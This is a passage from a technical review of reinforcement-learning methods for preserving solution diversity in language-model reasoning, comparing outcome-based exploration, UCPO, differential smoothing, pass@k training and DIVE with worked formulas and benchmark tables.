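| Bayesian Boundary Gating | fewer updates per rollout, possibly more rollouts | none | about 1 to 2.5 points below GRPO | at or above the base model |
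| Curriculum RL (Cai and colleagues) | up to 1.5 million extra samples per round | 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round | higher, but the figures conflict | 9.8 points above the base model |
| Withdrawn hints (Zhu and Han) | same number of steps, plus screening | 128 teacher solutions | 3 points above GRPO | above the base model on AIME |

Only comparisons within a study are reliable. SELF and Bayesian Boundary Gating both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the base model's pass@256 on Minerva was 66.9% in one study and 80.9% in the other. That 14-point gap is larger than either method's advantage on Minerva over ordinary training. SELF also used about 40,000 training problems, while Bayesian Boundary Gating used 7,500. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box.

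The comparison between gating and early stopping is one of the most direct among methods that don't use outside solutions, because the model, data and scoring were the same. Gating did better on both pass@1 and pass@256 on three benchmarks and tied on pass@256 on the fourth. But its lead in coverage over stopping after five epochs was only about seven problems on OlympiadBench, five on MinervaMath and three on AIME 2025, and each method was run once. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably try early stopping first.

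## Preserving variety among solutions to the same problem

A model can practise every problem in the right proportion and still settle on one way of solving each. Methods such as SELF and Bayesian Boundary Gating limit this only indirectly, by reducing practice on problems the model already solves. Other methods change how training treats different answers to the same problem. A model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers, so knowing how much variety it must lose as it becomes more accurate helps in judging these methods.

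### How much variety accuracy costs

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, worked this out for tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. They measured variety by entropy, in bits. Suppose a board has n legal moves, k of them equally good and the rest worse. A player who picks a good move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

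where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The player reaches this limit, the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling, by choosing evenly among the good moves and evenly among the bad ones. For a board with six legal moves, the ceiling is as follows.

| Accuracy | Three good moves | One good move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.58 bits | 2.16 bits |
| 80% | 2.31 bits | 1.19 bits |
| 100% | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

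When a position has only one good move, a perfectly accurate player must always make it. If there are three good moves, the player can choose among them with equal probability, which gives 1.58 bits of entropy with no loss of accuracy. Always making the same one of the three reduces variety without improving accuracy.

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on moves from a game solver for up to 18 passes through the data. The entropy of the model's moves dropped steeply in the first few passes, before accuracy was high, and ended up well below the maximum. Part of this gap may come from sampling only eight moves per board, which biases the entropy estimate downward. A player choosing evenly among six moves has an entropy of 2.58 bits, but a direct estimate from eight samples averages about 2.04 bits. This bias cannot explain why some models became almost deterministic.

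Much of the excess loss came from the training data. The standard version included only one good move for each board, even where several existed, so a model that fit it perfectly would always have chosen the same move for a given board. Models trained on every good move stayed more varied, although those that moved without reasoning first were often less accurate. Restoring variety after training was difficult. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73 for the original model but only 0.09 for a fine-tuned one.

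The study did not test a self-improvement loop. The solver supplied the moves, so the model could not remove a good move from the data by failing to sample it. The ceiling is also hard to apply to mathematics, where nobody has a complete list of correct solutions.

### Rewarding new final answers

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song and colleagues give the model a bonus for final answers it has rarely tried. If it has given the same answer to a question N times during training, the bonus is

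min(1, 1/√N)

multiplied by a small constant. The bonus is therefore 1 on the first occasion, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over many attempts. To stop a model from earning the bonus by writing a new number after the same reasoning, the update changes only the reasoning and not the final answer.

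This plain bonus consistently helped the models solve more training questions, but it clearly improved test scores in only one of four combinations of model and dataset. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewards the models too often for returning to answers already known to be wrong. Exploration bonuses come from settings where rewards are noisy and a second try is informative, whereas checking the same answer against an answer key gives the same result every time.

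They therefore tried bonuses that can become negative. One version subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group. Another subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes negative once the model has given an answer more than four times. Both versions switch the bonus off when every answer in a group is correct, since it would otherwise penalise the model for being consistently correct. A third method ignores earlier answers and penalises each answer by the share of the group that repeats it.

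The table shows pass@32 on the test questions, averaged over three runs. The best score is the highest at any checkpoint, and the final scores are from after 700 steps.

| Model and training questions | Ordinary RL, best | Ordinary RL, final | Constant baseline, final | Repetition penalty, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, easier | 46.5% | 39.5% | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder | 47.4% | 36.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
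| Qwen-2.5-7B, easier | 63.4% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, harder | 62.7% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

The repetition penalty gave the best final pass@32 of these methods in all four cases, and its pass@1 was at least as high as that of ordinary training. But ordinary training had a higher pass@32 at its best checkpoint than the repetition penalty had at the end of training. Picking the best checkpoint by test score inflates the best-checkpoint scores, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that early stopping would again be a strong alternative.

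Neither kind of bonus distinguishes between correct solutions that end in the same number. In groups of eight, the repetition penalty raised the number of different final answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions and left it at 2.3 on solved ones. The penalty usefully keeps the model searching on problems it has not yet solved, but it does not directly protect a second method on problems the model can already solve.

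### Making correct answers equally likely

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, acts directly on the correct answers. Let Z be the success rate, q each correct answer's share of it, and u an equal share for every correct answer. The method maximises

log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a penalty that disappears only when all the correct answers are equally likely, and τ sets its strength.

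Suppose two equally correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.2. The shares q are then 0.75 and 0.25, and both equal shares are 0.5. In the simple softmax model, a gradient step of size 1 changes the logit of a correct answer with probability p by

(1 − τ)q + τu − p

| τ | Change for the answer at 0.6 | Change for the answer at 0.2 | Ratio after the step |
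|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same direction as GRPO) | +0.15 | +0.05 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.175 | 2.6 |

GRPO pushes the likelier answer up three times as hard as the rarer one, so the ratio between them grows from 3. The uniform-correct rule shifts the push towards the rarer answer, but it reduces the ratio only when τ is larger than the failure rate, 1 − Z. At τ = 0.2, the value Lochab and colleagues used, this requires a success rate above 80%. At lower success rates the ratio still grows, but more slowly than under GRPO.

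The version used in training is weaker than the objective. It redistributes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct answers in a group, shifting it towards the less likely ones. If the wrong answers keep their usual advantages, all the advantages still sum to zero and the "− p" in the formula drops out. With large groups, the two logits then rise in the proportion 0.70 to 0.30, compared with 0.75 to 0.25 under GRPO. The gap between them therefore keeps widening for any τ below 1. When every answer in the group is correct, the advantages are all zero, so the update does not even out the answers' probabilities.

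Long solutions cause another difficulty, because the weights depend on the probability of the entire text. If two correct solutions are each 500 tokens long, with average token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the second is about 76,000 times less likely and receives practically all of the share that τ sets aside. In a group with four correct solutions and τ = 0.2, the least likely one would get twice the weight of each of the others. That solution might use a new method, or it might just be longer or oddly worded.

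The results are still encouraging. Lochab and colleagues trained three models for two passes through 10,000 problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1, then average pass@64.

| Model | GRPO | Pass@k training | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 35.1 / 77.9 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
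| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 / 68.4 | 28.8 / 71.1 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO, with almost no extra computing time. Only the smallest model's pass@1 dropped noticeably. Much of the gain comes from small benchmarks. The largest improvement, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems, while the gains on the much larger OlympiadBench were 1.6, 0.3 and 2.5 points.

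The average share of equations unique to one correct solution also rose, from 18.2% to 21.5%. This comes closer to measuring method than a word count does, although the same equation in different notation would count as new. Increasing τ further did not help. At τ = 0.5, the smallest model's pass@64 on AIME 2024 fell below GRPO's.

### Different treatment for right and wrong answers

An older way to preserve variety is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over its possible answers. The bonus doesn't separate useful variety from useless variety, and since most unlikely answers are wrong, it encourages new mistakes along with new solutions. In tests by Lochab and colleagues on their smallest model, the best setting of an entropy bonus raised average pass@64 by only 0.2 points.

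Differential smoothing, from Gai and colleagues, gives correct answers a bonus for being unlikely and gives wrong answers a penalty for being unlikely:

correct answer: reward − γ₁ log p

wrong answer: reward + γ₂ log p

Since log p is negative, the first line adds to the reward and the second subtracts from it. At the exact optimum with a KL penalty of strength β, a correct answer with base probability p ends up with probability proportional to p^(1 − γ₁/β). If γ₁ is half of β, the ratio between the probabilities of the answers that started at 0.6 and 0.2 falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. If γ₁ equals β, the two become equally likely. For wrong answers the exponent is 1 + γ₂/β, so the probability of a rare mistake shrinks by a larger factor than that of a common one, and the total probability of a mistake falls.

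Gai and colleagues prove that treating the two groups differently can do at least as well as a general entropy bonus on both accuracy and variety. Their proof assumes that the training program has access to the correct reward for every possible answer, which removes the sampling problem that they say starts the collapse.

Their experiments do not depend on the assumption. Across several models and five mathematics benchmarks, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. They also compared both methods with a base model, using far more attempts than most studies.

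| Attempts | GRPO minus base model | Differential smoothing minus base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO fell behind the base model somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, while differential smoothing stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Differential smoothing did not always beat GRPO, however, which did slightly better at 64 attempts.

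The rule for wrong answers may be counterproductive on problems the model has never solved. If every attempt fails, the least likely mistakes receive the largest penalties, which pushes the model back towards its usual mistakes. Song and colleagues' bonuses instead push it away from those mistakes. A developer could reasonably apply the penalty only to groups of attempts with at least one correct answer.

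### Putting more weight on wrong answers

Another approach, W-REINFORCE (Zhu et al., 2025), trains a model mainly by suppressing its wrong answers. According to *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning is that the freed probability then goes to other answers in line with how likely each already was.

Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones produce the same update when averaged over all the answers a model might sample. In the example, either method raises the logit of the likelier correct answer by 0.12 and that of the other correct answer by 0.04, so the gap between them still widens.

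Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two correct answers. A small group of samples may by chance contain more of one than the other, and rewarding the correct samples then makes that answer more likely than the other. Penalising a wrong answer raises the logits of both correct answers by the same amount, so they stay equally likely. Learning from failures therefore removes one source of the initial imbalance, but it does not correct an imbalance that already exists.

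Chen and colleagues recovered about half of the lost coverage by cutting the weight of correct answers to 0.3. With rewards of 1 and −1, this cut also makes the average update 35% smaller, so some of the benefit could come from changing the model less. However, common optimisers rescale updates, which would partly undo this reduction.

Xu and colleagues also note the limits of relying on failures alone. Single-attempt accuracy improves slowly, and a weak model may have few good answers for the freed probability to reach. Their own method keeps some positive reinforcement. It uses rewards of 1 and −1 and computes

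advantage = (reward − group mean) / √(group variance + δ²), minus 1 if the answer is wrong

The constant δ limits the size of the first part. Correct answers get a larger advantage on problems where successes are rare, and every wrong answer gets a substantial penalty, even when the whole group fails. All the correct answers in a group still receive the same advantage, so the method cannot favour a rarer solution over a common one.

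### Training on pass@k itself

Training directly on pass@k seems a natural response to concern that it falls. Pass@k training, which Lochab and colleagues included in their comparison, rewards a set of k attempts when at least one succeeds. For a single problem, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by the rate given earlier, k(1 − p)^(k − 1). With k = 4, the factor is 3.4 at a success rate of 0.05 and 0.03 at 0.8.

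The factor is the same for every correct answer to a problem. In the example, it shrinks both pushes to about 3% of their usual size, so the push on the likelier answer is still three times as large as the other. Pass@k training therefore moves effort from easy problems to hard ones, much as problem gating does, but it does not make the correct solutions to a problem more equally likely.

For the three models in the UCPO comparison, pass@k training lowered single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) by about five to seven points compared with GRPO, while raising pass@64 by only 0.2 to 3.1 points. UCPO did better on both measures for all three models. Gai and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a related method, which also collapsed in training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

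There is a good argument for using pass@k to diagnose narrowing instead of training on it. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being correct and answer B a 40% chance. Always answering A gives an expected pass@4 of 60%. Choosing at random between A and B raises it to 94% but lowers pass@1 to 50%. Training on pass@4 therefore rewards hedging, which helps someone who can check four answers but does not add to the model's knowledge. A larger factor also cannot help on problems where no sampled answer is correct.

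### Choosing varied pairs for preference training

DIVE, from Qin and colleagues, changes the training data and keeps the DPO loss as it is. Each round adds the model's new answers to a pool that holds all the answers from earlier rounds. A filter removes answers whose meaning is far from the rest, because an early version that selected for variety alone seemed to pick poor ones. DIVE then starts from a random answer and repeatedly adds whichever remaining answer makes the selection most varied. It uses these selections to form at most five preference pairs per problem.

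The table compares DIVE with ordinary iterative DPO for Mistral-7B, with 50 samples per problem in each round. Both columns use the best of six rounds.

| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences, correct answers | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Dissimilarity in meaning, correct answers | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy with one attempt | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
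| Solved within 50 attempts | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

Variety rose substantially without reducing single-attempt accuracy, but the model did not solve more problems in 50 attempts. With ten samples per round, the share of problems solved in 50 attempts rose by three points on MATH and barely changed on GSM8K, so there is no consistent effect. On GSM8K, the model also produced more distinct sequences of equations, a measure of variety that did not guide the selection.

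Qin and colleagues compared the growing pool, which keeps old answers, with a version that discarded them and drew more new ones each round to reach the same pool size. The growing pool needed 60 samples per question over six rounds instead of 210, and it gave more varied models. A model that has already narrowed is less able to produce the variety it has lost, so a developer should save correct answers from the start.

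### What each method keeps

The methods protect different things, and a score for one kind of variety says little about another.

| Method | What its rule compares | Best evidence of what it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based exploration | final answers | varied attempts at unsolved problems, higher final pass@32 |
| UCPO | probabilities of whole solutions | more varied equations, higher pass@64 |
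| Differential smoothing | probabilities of whole solutions | solved problems, up to 8,192 attempts |
| More weight on wrong answers | right and wrong only | solved problems, in part |
| Pass@k training | success rates of problems | solved problems, at a cost in pass@1 |
| DIVE | wording and meaning | wording and equations, but no consistent gain in solved problems |

None of these studies directly counted distinct solution methods. Two solutions can differ in most of their words, and even in the order of their equations, and still use the same idea. Researchers could improve on this by having a separate model sort correct solutions by method, checking a sample of its decisions by hand, and applying the uniform-correct rule to the groups instead of to individual texts. The two-answer example would then describe real training much more closely.

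### Longer runs and larger models

DIVE has the best record over repeated rounds. Its variety held steady or rose across all six rounds, while ordinary DPO's fell. Outcome-based exploration slowed the loss of pass@32 but did not stop it. For Llama on the harder questions, the score with the repetition penalty fell from 46.9% at its best checkpoint to 41.0% at the end, while the score under ordinary training fell from 47.4% to 36.2%. The UCPO runs lasted only about 300 steps, which is too short to show whether its lead would last.

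All of these experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Larger models often write much longer answers, which could be a problem for rules based on the probability of a whole text. If the two solutions in the earlier example were 5,000 tokens long instead of 500, the factor of 76,000 between their probabilities would become roughly 10⁴⁹. Differential smoothing uses the logarithm of the probability, which would grow only tenfold, but the method would still tend to reward length. Dividing the logarithm by the number of tokens would reduce this effect.

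### When less variety does no harm

Some tasks have little useful variety to preserve. Gai and colleagues calculated the average number of different correct solutions per problem in four tasks and measured how an ordinary entropy bonus changed pass@8.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
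| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus hurt on tasks with few correct solutions and helped on tasks with many. Four tasks are too few to rule out other explanations, but the pattern is consistent with the entropy ceiling, under which an accurate player has less room for variety when there are fewer good moves.

Losing alternative wordings of one method is also harmless for most purposes, and a user who asks once may prefer a model that always uses its most reliable method. This becomes a problem if that method stops working. Lochab and colleagues prove that if some unknown set of correct answers becomes unavailable, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers has the highest worst-case success rate. A model that always succeeds, using one method 75% of the time and another 25%, drops to a 25% success rate if the first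 method fails. With an even split, it would drop to 50%. A developer can test for this before release by forbidding the model's most-used method on problems that have another and measuring how often it still succeeds.
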